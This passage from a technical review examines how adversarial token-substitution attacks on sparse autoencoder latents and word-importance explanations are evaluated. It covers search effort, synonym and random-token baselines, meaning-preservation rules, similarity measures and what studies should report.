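The untargeted attack evaluated up to 2,000 candidates at each position, in 10 rounds of 200, and kept the most damaging one, while the synonym test averaged the results of 50 swaps. The attack would therefore look more damaging even if synonyms and arbitrary tokens had the same effects. Suppose the share of overlap lost to a single swap follows a bell curve with a mean of 31% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The worst of 50 swaps would then remove about 54% of the overlap, and the worst of 2,000 about 65%, which would account for most of the gap. Li and colleagues don't report the actual spread.

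Searching over synonyms would show how much damage an attacker can do while keeping the meaning. The loss must be at least the 31% average, and it can't exceed what a perfect search over all tokens would achieve. If it were close to 31%, the freedom to use tokens other than synonyms would explain nearly the whole gap. If it were close to 75%, the latents would be fragile even under a meaning constraint, and the lack of one in the main attacks would matter much less.

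The experiment would also take little compute. A text of 15 tokens with five synonyms for each has only 75 versions with one token swapped, so a program could try them all and find the true worst case. Li and colleagues could get a first estimate without new runs by reporting the worst of their 50 swaps instead of the average.

For single latents, the freedom to change the text's meaning probably matters more than the search, at least among the strongest latents. Synonym swaps flipped 0.0% of the selected latents on average. Because a share can't be negative, an average that rounds to zero means that hardly any of the 50 swaps flipped a selected latent. Short texts have few other synonyms to try, so a search would find little more. In the first version of the paper, attacks that could use any token switched off 23–34% of the strongest latents.

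A baseline without a search would put random tokens at the same positions. If random tokens removed 65% of the overlap, almost any intrusion would disrupt the latents, and the search would add little. That would be a problem for anyone who uses SAEs on messy text, but it would be weak evidence about skilled attackers. If random tokens removed 35%, damaging tokens would be rare and the attack would depend mostly on the search. Without this baseline, readers are likely to attribute the whole loss to the attack.

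*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a gradient-guided attack with random tokens in language models, though it measured outputs and internal activations, not SAE latents. The attack chose random positions in long passages, used gradients to shortlist 50 tokens for each position, and inserted the one that made the passage least probable under the model. The control put a random token at every position the attack had changed. The attack disrupted outputs more than the control did in all six models tested, and in GPT-2 it also disrupted activations more. Searching for tokens therefore probably matters for SAE latents too, but these results don't show how much.

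Chan and colleagues also compared random tokens with synonyms when neither was chosen by a search. Log perplexity, a measure of surprise, was 3.92 for unaltered text. Replacing 5% of the tokens at random raised it by 0.89, while replacing words with synonyms at the same rate raised it by 0.30. The text that GPT-2 then generated had an edit distance from its usual output of 18% for random tokens and 13% for synonyms. Dropping the synonym rule thus made the increase in log perplexity about three times as large, but the edit distance only about 40% larger. Part of the difference in log perplexity arises because random tokens are unlikely wherever they appear.

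Both missing experiments are necessary because the two effects may not be additive. Yoo and colleagues ran ten search methods with each of three sources of replacement words. The table gives the success rates of the least and most successful methods against BERT.

| Source of replacements | MR | SNLI | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 17.0–21.8% | 18.3–20.1% | 29.9–47.2% |
| WordNet | 53.4–65.8% | 46.2–52.6% | 53.7–74.9% |
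| HowNet, a database of word meanings | 48.8–82.4% | 68.4–89.4% | 72.3–96.6% |

On all three datasets, the choice of search method mattered least with counter-fitted vectors, where attacks succeeded least often, and most with HowNet, where they succeeded most often. On MR, it changed the success rate by about 5 points with counter-fitted vectors and 34 with HowNet. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern. Optimisation-based attacks brought no improvement under constraints and only a slight one without them, while simple rules that picked nearby words without querying the model often succeeded.

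If latents behave the same way, search will add little when substitutions are limited to synonyms and more when any token is allowed. But a classifier attack can stop once the predicted category changes, while an attack on latent overlap can always try to reduce the overlap further. Search may therefore matter more for latents than these results suggest.

### Choices that make latents look more fragile

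Leaving out the meaning check is the most obvious way to raise apparent fragility, because correct responses to a change in meaning then count as failures. On classifiers, Morris and colleagues found that stricter constraints cut attack success rates by 71 to 88 percentage points. Nobody has measured the equivalent drop for latents, and the synonym search described above would be the simplest way to do so.

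A budget that allows any token in the vocabulary also allows code fragments, symbols and foreign words. Li and colleagues print 20 altered texts in their tables of successful attacks on the four datasets. Only seven of the inserted tokens are ordinary English words, such as "defenses" and "estate". The others include "MyBatis" (a programming tool), the Portuguese word "atividade" and the word fragment "uxley". These examples may not be typical, since Li and colleagues chose them to illustrate effective attacks.

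Odd tokens can lower the overlap ratio without deactivating any of the original latents. Suppose the ratio compares the 80 strongest latents and a code fragment brings 20 new ones into the top 80. The ratio then can't exceed 75%, even if every original latent stays active. The size of this effect is unknown. An experimenter could estimate it by repeating the attack with a vocabulary of common English words, which would exclude stray code but still allow changes of meaning.

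Short texts may also make latents look fragile, because each token carries more of the content. Li and colleagues compared headlines with longer sentences and found no sign of this, but they couldn't isolate length, so the size of the effect remains unmeasured. The effect should depend on where the experimenter reads the latents. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* averages activations over all tokens in a text. If an edit changed only one token's activation, the average would move by an eighth of that change in an 8-token headline and by a sixty-fourth in a 64-token passage. In practice the edit also affects later tokens, so averaging dilutes the change less. A clean test would place the same headline, with the same edit, in passages of different lengths.

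The unit of the budget also matters. Chan and colleagues measured its effect, though again on outputs. Altering 5% of tokens changed GPT-2's generated text by 18%, while altering 5% of characters changed it by 54%. These budgets are unequal because, if words have five letters, random changes to 5% of characters affect about 23% of words. Readers can often still understand the misspelled words, so the larger disruption doesn't imply a larger change in the input's meaning.

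Experimenters can also raise an attack's success rate by choosing latents they already know can flip, as Li and colleagues did in their targeted tests.

### Choices that make latents look more stable

Li and colleagues average over positions, although a real attacker would choose the best one. For a ten-token text, they run 11 trials. Suppose that 30% of trials switch off a latent. An attacker free to choose the position would succeed on 98% of texts if success at each position were independent of the others, but on only 30% if each text were vulnerable either everywhere or nowhere. The published averages are consistent with both cases. The share of texts with at least one success would distinguish them, and it can be calculated from the existing trials without further attacks.

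A weak search also lowers apparent fragility. The 2,000-candidate figure overstates how much of the vocabulary the untargeted attack explored. Each round draws 200 candidates from a shortlist of 300, with repeats, so it tests about 146 different tokens on average. If none of them improves on the current text, the next round uses the same shortlist. Ten rounds therefore test at most about 1,500 of the 256,000 tokens at each position, and sometimes far fewer. Li and colleagues don't measure how much a longer search would gain. A graph of the remaining overlap after each round would show whether it was still falling when the search stopped.

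More search effort brings diminishing returns in attacks on classifiers. In tests by Yoo and colleagues, the most thorough method, particle swarm optimisation, typically needed 6.3 times as many queries as the next best but succeeded only 1.2 percentage points more often. Li and colleagues can choose from a vocabulary far larger than a list of synonyms, so their search may gain more from extra effort.

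Dead latents, which no text can activate, lower the success rate of attempts to switch latents on. They probably explain why some tests by Li and colleagues always failed. The number of dead latents varies widely. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, only 51.5% of the 65,536 latents in an SAE on Gemma 2 9B were ever active. If an attack could switch on 60% of the working latents, a random sample from that whole dictionary would show a success rate of about 31%. Excluding latents that never activate on a large sample of ordinary text corrects for this. Feature sensitivity avoids the problem because it counts only latents that were active on the original text.

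A different weakness of sensitivity is that easy paraphrases raise it. A paraphrase that keeps most of the original words will also keep the latents that respond to those words active, whether or not those latents track meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* does not break its results down by the share of words kept, so the size of this effect is unknown. The paper's control with paraphrases of unrelated texts allows a rough correction for latents that would have been active anyway. If the 45% in that control is the rate expected by chance, the 69% on true paraphrases is only 24 points above chance out of a possible 55, or about 44%.

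### When the test texts matter more than the SAE

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* also shows how much a result can depend on the texts. In the same five SAEs, rare latents were on average 11.8 percentage points less sensitive on the collection of 1,712 paraphrase pairs than on the collection of 148. Changing the training method, which was the paper's repair, had a smaller effect, raising sensitivity on the larger collection by 8.8 points.

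The gap can't come from fitting the SAEs to the smaller collection, because their training used no paraphrases. Chance could explain the gap, but that isn't very likely. The paper's standard errors, 1.7 and 0.7 points, measure variation between training runs, not between samples of texts. The 148 pairs come from about 74 source texts. Even if all the rare latents in a text survived or dropped out together, the sampling error would be about 6 points, roughly half the gap.

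The texts in the larger set may be harder, or its paraphrases may be looser. The reviewers rejected 5 of the first 300 pairs collected for the smaller set. The larger set has exactly two pairs for each of its 856 source texts, so the reviewers either accepted every pair or removed both pairs for some texts. New judges could rate a sample from each set to show whether the paraphrases differ in quality.

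Comparing SAEs on the same texts is much safer than comparing them across different texts, which can reverse their ranking. The repair helped on both collections, and each time the repaired and unrepaired SAEs were tested on identical pairs. On the smaller collection, the SAE with 3,072 latents scored 0.650 and the one with 12,288 scored 0.585. If the researchers had tested the smaller SAE on the harder texts, and it had also lost 11.8 points there, it would have scored 0.532 and looked less stable than the larger one.

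The same problem affects the synonym results of Li and colleagues, who tested their five SAEs on different pairs of texts. The most and least stable SAEs differed by 7 points, and the choice of texts could account for the whole difference.

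## How can change in the text and change in the explanation be compared?

A change in the latents may be a correct response to a change in meaning, so a fair test has to compare the sizes of the two changes. Researchers who attack translation systems and word-importance explanations have proposed ways to do this. Their results show that the outcome of the test can depend heavily on how the experimenter measures each change.

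### A rule from machine translation

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an attack on a translation model succeeds only if the translation loses more meaning than the input did. They measure the input side with a similarity score, s_src, which is 1 if the altered sentence is the same as the original. On the output side, a is the similarity of the original translation to a human reference translation, and b is the similarity of the new translation to the same reference. The relative loss is

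d_tgt = (a − b) / a, or 0 if b is at least a

and the attack succeeds if

s_src + d_tgt > 1

Suppose the original translation scores 0.60 and the new one 0.30, so the relative loss, d_tgt, is 0.5. If the altered input has a similarity of 0.8, the sum is 1.3 and the attack succeeds. If its similarity is only 0.4, the sum is 0.9 and the attack fails, because the input lost 60% of its meaning and the translation only 50%. Michel and colleagues use the relative loss to compare languages that are easy to translate with harder ones.

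They changed three words per sentence under different constraints. The table shows average results for one of their French-to-English models.

| Allowed replacements | Input similarity | Relative loss in translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| One of the 10 nearest words in the model's embedding space | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

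The unconstrained attack, which could substitute any word, damaged the translations most, but only the letter swaps passed the test on average. A training experiment suggests that the unconstrained attack had changed the meaning of the text. When Michel and colleagues trained the model only on altered inputs paired with the original translations, its score on ordinary text fell from 55.7 to 53.4 with unconstrained replacements, but only to 55.6 with letter swaps.

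The rule depends on how well its similarity scores match human judgment. Michel and colleagues used chrF, which counts the short character sequences that two texts share, because it agreed best with human ratings, but the correlation was only 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English. One of their examples of a failed attack misspells two words in "C'était en Juillet 1969". The translation changes from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969." The new translation has lost the month, but its measured loss is zero. The misspelled French sentence has a similarity score of only 0.54, although the misspellings are easy to read. With human ratings, this attack would probably have counted as a success.

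### What the same rule needs for latents

Translation has a human reference to compare with, but latents have no answer key. The natural substitute is the active set on the original text. It also needs a scale, because unrelated texts share some latents and good synonyms change some. Let o be the latent overlap between the original and the altered text. One possible scale is

d_lat = (o_same − o) / (o_same − o_diff), limited to between 0 and 1

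Here o_same is the average overlap between a text and careful rewordings of it, and o_diff is the average overlap between unrelated texts. If o_same is 0.70, o_diff is 0.30 and an attack leaves an overlap of 0.45, then d_lat is (0.70 − 0.45)/(0.70 − 0.30), or about 0.63.

Michel and colleagues provide a scale for people to rate how well a text's meaning is preserved, from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning in well-formed language). A rating of 3, for texts that agree on the key information but differ in details, converts to 0.6. The sum is then 1.23, so the latents changed more than the meaning. A rating of 1, for texts that share only a topic, gives a sum of 0.83.

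The sum can also reveal the opposite failure. For latents, a sum far below 1 means that the meaning changed but the latents hardly did. For example, if "Colgate to expand workforce" gets a rating of 1 and d_lat is 0.1, the sum is 0.3. In translation, a low sum means only that the attack did not work.

This analogue has two weaknesses. First, a 40% loss of meaning need not produce a d_lat of 0.4, because a human rating measures the change in meaning while d_lat is based on the overlap between sets of latents. In translation, both sides are sentences. An experimenter could estimate the normal relation from several hundred ordinary edits with human ratings, then test whether the attack's effect is unusually large for its rating. Second, the scale treats the loss under good synonyms as normal. An SAE that lost half its latents after every synonym swap could still get a d_lat of zero, so the results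 must also include o_same.

A small edit can also push d_lat to its maximum of 1. In the first version of the study by Li and colleagues, replacing one token left Art & Science sentences with less overlap on Gemma 2 9B (20%) than unrelated sentences had (30%), so d_lat would be 1. The sum then exceeds 1 for any rating above zero, even if the new token reversed the meaning. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both scores and using the sum only where a single number is needed, which is good advice here too.

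### Attacks on word-importance explanations

Word-importance explanations score each word's influence on a classifier's decision. Attacks on these explanations resemble attacks on latents because success in both is a matter of degree. The explanation attacks have the extra safeguard that the classifier must still predict the same category. The table lists the main limits of four such attacks. All four also leave very common words unchanged.

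| Attack | Source of replacements | Share of words | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainFooler (2021) | 50 nearest counter-fitted vectors | Up to 50% | Same part of speech, sentence-similarity limit |
| TextExplanationFooler (2022) | Counter-fitted vectors | Set maximum | Same part of speech |
| TransformerExplanationAttack (2022) | 15 words proposed by a language model | Maximum set between 1% and 40% | None on word meaning |
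| XAIFooler (2023) | Counter-fitted vectors | Set maximum | Same part of speech, top-ranked words protected |

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* presents ExplainFooler, which reduced the rank correlation between the old and new word scores by over 20% while changing under 10% of the words on average. One example turns "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick". The classifier still labels it negative, but its confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57. Because the classifier's response to the text has clearly changed, some change in the explanation may be accurate.

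Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, introduced TextExplanationFooler and compared it with a control that picks random words and random synonyms under the same word-level filters. The attacks of Li and colleagues lack such a control. TextExplanationFooler's filters let some serious changes through. In a news item about Romania, the attack replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton". The correlation between the word scores fell to −0.07, but the item now names a different politician.

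XAIFooler attacks LIME, a method that deletes random words from many copies of a text, records the classifier's output for each copy and fits a simple model to the results. Because the deletions are random, LIME can give different explanations of the same text. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this variation before running any attacks. They varied the number of copies from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. Average similarity was 84.0% for descriptions of medical symptoms, 82.0% for tweets and 71.5% for film reviews, although the texts were unchanged. They argue that ExplainFooler's tests overstated LIME's instability by using only 500 copies.

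They also object to attacks that replace the most important words, because removing an explanation's top word necessarily changes the explanation. XAIFooler therefore leaves those words unchanged. Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint", from the symptom "joint pain", from third to 11th place in the explanation, while the predicted disease stayed the same. The equivalent for a latent is to leave the word that activates it unchanged. Li and colleagues did this when they switched off a latent at "hurled" by changing a different word.

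An SAE's encoder has no random step, so the same activation always produces the same latents. A baseline for SAEs therefore has to come from harmless edits instead of repeated runs.

### Dividing one change by the other

TransformerExplanationAttack comes with a different way to compare the two changes. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the text and look for the largest ratio:

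k = max of (change in explanation) / (change in text)

The maximum covers nearby texts with the same predicted category, and a high k means a fragile explanation. This k is unrelated to the k in TopK. The change in the explanation is (1 − r)/2, where r is the correlation between the old and new word scores. One measure of the change in the text is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings.

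The paper's shortest example starts from "press the delete key". Replacing "press" with "hit" gives r = −0.05 and a text change of about 0.02, so the ratio is about 0.525/0.02, or 26. The paper reports 30, calculated from unrounded values. The older attack replaced "press" with "newspaper", which gives r = 0.6 and a text change of 0.2. The ratio is about 1, so the nonsensical edit scores low, as it should.

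The small denominator makes the ratio unstable. A text change that rounds to 0.02 could be between 0.015 and 0.025, so the ratio could be between 21 and 35. Errors by the sentence encoder matter even more. The reversed drug instruction in the audit by Frias has a cosine of 0.96, which would also count as a text change of 0.02, so an explanation that responded strongly to the reversal would look extremely fragile. In another of the attack's examples, "ben vs. the streak" becomes "ben vs. the steelers", which sets the Pittsburgh quarterback Ben Roethlisberger against his own team. The encoder similarity is 0.97, and the ratio is 14.9.

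The search also doesn't quite match the definition. At each step, the published algorithm keeps the word that changes the explanation most, without dividing by the change in the text. A search for the largest ratio might select smaller edits, so the reported values of k are probably too low.

The result also depends on the measure of text change. Ivankay and colleagues plot k, the ratio of explanation change to text change, against the share of words changed, and summarise each attack by the area under its curve. The new attack's area was typically 30% to 50% larger than the old one's when they measured text change with sentence encoders, and 50% to 150% larger when they used the increase in perplexity. For latents, human ratings would be a safer denominator than either, but an edit that judges rate as perfect would have zero text change, making the ratio infinite. It is simpler to group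 edits by rating and report the change in the latents for each group.

### How the measure of the explanation affects the verdict

The measure used to compare explanations can matter just as much. In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) attacked LIME and compared its explanations using nine measures of similarity between ranked word lists, counting an attack as successful if it pushed the similarity below a threshold. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) then gave partial credit when a word in the old explanation had a synonym in the new one.

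The table shows six of the measures. The first column of numbers is for one pair of explanations, from a text about heartburn in which the attack changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". The other two columns give success rates on symptom descriptions at a 50% similarity threshold.

| Measure | Similarity of the heartburn pair | Success rate | Success rate with credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
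| Kendall | 0.10 | 100% | 96% |
| Spearman | 0.50 | 92% | 0% |
| Jaccard | 0.72 | 98% | 8% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.74 | 8% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.75 | 24% | 24% |
| Jaccard, weighted by importance | 0.90 | 2% | Not tested |

The same two explanations can be 10% similar by one measure and 90% similar by another. Weighting words by importance reduces the attack success rate under Jaccard from 98% to 2%, because most of the words that enter or leave the explanation have little influence. Rank-biased overlap compares the top word, the top two, the top three and so on, and lowering its parameter p puts more weight on the first few words.

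The formula Burger and colleagues give for Kendall's measure counts the positions at which two lists differ, much as Hamming distance does for texts. If one word moves from last place to first, every other word shifts down one place, so the lists differ at every position. This helps explain why nearly every attack succeeded. Burger and colleagues rightly consider the measure useless for LIME.

Each measure was used both to guide the search for attacks and to judge whether they succeeded, so the success rates don't isolate its effect on the judgment. The attacks that succeeded under Jaccard at this threshold changed 17% of the words on average, compared with 5% for rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5. The synonym correction isolates this effect better because it rescored attacks that had already succeeded. However, it bases partial credit on ordinary word vectors, which often place antonyms close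 together, so some of the failures it removed may have been real.

Latents avoid one of these problems, since an SAE's dictionary stays the same when a word is removed from the text. But a dictionary can contain near-duplicate latents, which have almost the same decoder direction. If one replaces another, an overlap measure counts the change as a complete loss. Partial credit based on the similarity of their decoder directions would correct for this.

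### Three verdicts on the same latents

Suppose that a JumpReLU SAE gives these activations before and after an edit, and that all other latents are inactive both times.

| Latent | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 20 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered text | 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

- Top-3 overlap is 1/3, or 0.33. The strongest latents are A, B and C before the edit and A, D and E after it.
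- Jaccard overlap is 4/7, or 0.57. Seven latents are active on at least one of the texts, and four of them (A, B, D and E) are active on both.
- Activation-weighted cosine, which compares the two full rows of numbers, is 415/√(430 × 431), or 0.96.

With a threshold of 0.5, the latents are unstable by the first measure and stable by the other two. With a threshold of 0.6, they are stable only by the cosine.

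The cosine is high almost entirely because of latent A, and it falls to 0.49 without that latent. If A is active on every text, perhaps because it responds to a fixed prompt, it gives no information about whether the explanation changed. Experimenters who use this measure should therefore also report it without the latents that are active on nearly all texts.

Overlap and Jaccard can give different impressions of the same lists. If two lists of equal length have an overlap of o, their Jaccard index is o/(2 − o). The 68.7% overlap that Li and colleagues found after synonym swaps on the larger Gemma 2 9B SAE would be a Jaccard index of about 0.52. The same change in latents would therefore be a 31% loss measured by overlap and a 48% loss measured by Jaccard.

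### How far did the activation move?

The change in the model's own activation h is a useful baseline for all three measures. In the example above, if the decoder directions are at right angles and have equal length, and the SAE reconstructs h exactly with no offset, the cosine between the old and new h is also 0.96. Although this cosine is close to 1, h has moved by 27% of its original length.

Bolik and colleagues made this kind of comparison for single words. They grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" once by the cosine similarity of their activations and once by the Jaccard overlap of their active latents, then compared both groupings with human categories. The latents recovered the categories no more reliably than the activations did, and their best score was lower. The two measures gave related but not identical rankings of the words. Bolik and colleagues did not attack the words,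 but the same two measures would suit an attack.

A cosine of 0.96 and a Jaccard index of 0.57 are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would mean little, but the experimenter can compare them by converting each to a percentile. This requires making perhaps 1,000 ordinary one-word edits and recording how far each one moves h and the latents. If an attack moves h further than 60% of those edits do and the latents further than 99%, the encoder has probably amplified a modest change. If both figures are 99%, the language model's own activations changed a lot, and the latents may reflect that change accurately. Subtracting the average activation from each h before computing the cosine also helps, because a large component shared by all texts makes any two of them look alike.

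### What to report

A reader needs the following details to judge how much of a result comes from the SAE and how much from the test.

- **Budget.** State the unit, the largest number of edits, the permitted operations and vocabulary, and the share of each text that actually changed. Include failed attempts. Burger and colleagues give the share of words changed only for attacks that succeeded, which leaves out the texts that resisted.
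- **Meaning checks.** Name each model and threshold, and state whether the check compares the altered text with the original or with the previous version.
- **Human validation.** Give the number of judges, their question, the pass mark and the share of successful altered texts that passed.
- **Search effort.** Give the number of candidates tested per text and the stopping rule. In one example from Burger and colleagues, changing four words of a tweet reduced the similarity to 26.5%, while changing one word reduced it to 28.9%. A search that stops at the first success, or never tries to undo an edit, can make a one-word weakness look like a four-word one.
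- **Average or worst case.** Say which one the result is, separately for positions, candidate words and texts.
- **Latents.** Name the layer and the token at which the experimenter read them, the rule for choosing them, and at least two measures of change.
- **Baselines.** Report the change after random tokens, good synonyms and unrelated texts, and the change in h each time.

SAE studies from 2025 and 2026 cover different parts of this list.

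| Study | Size of the change | Human check of the new texts | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One token, or up to three in the first version | None reported | Synonym swaps, linear probes |
| Tian and colleagues | New passages, no limit | Blind comparison of 102 passages | Genuine passages, passages for other latents |
| *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* | Full paraphrases, no limit | Review by hand, no ratings reported | Paraphrases of other texts |
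| Bolik and colleagues | One to five adjectives | None for the adjective phrases | Random mixtures of latent directions |

Results at several budgets are more informative than a result at one. Suppose that one SAE loses 40%, 45% and 50% of its latents after one, two and three word changes, and another loses 20%, 45% and 70%. The second SAE appears more robust after one change, the first appears more robust after three, and they appear equal after two. Averaging would hide this difference because the mean loss is 45% for both, as would the area under the curve from one to three changes.

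Attacks on word-importance explanations already produce curves of explanation change against the number of words changed. ExplainFooler keeps its best altered text at each number of changed words, up to half the words in the text. It builds each altered text on the previous one, so an early choice can prevent it from finding the most damaging combination of three or four words. A separate search at each budget would avoid this but take more compute. For latents, a second curve could plot the same results against human ratings of how well the meaning is preserved.
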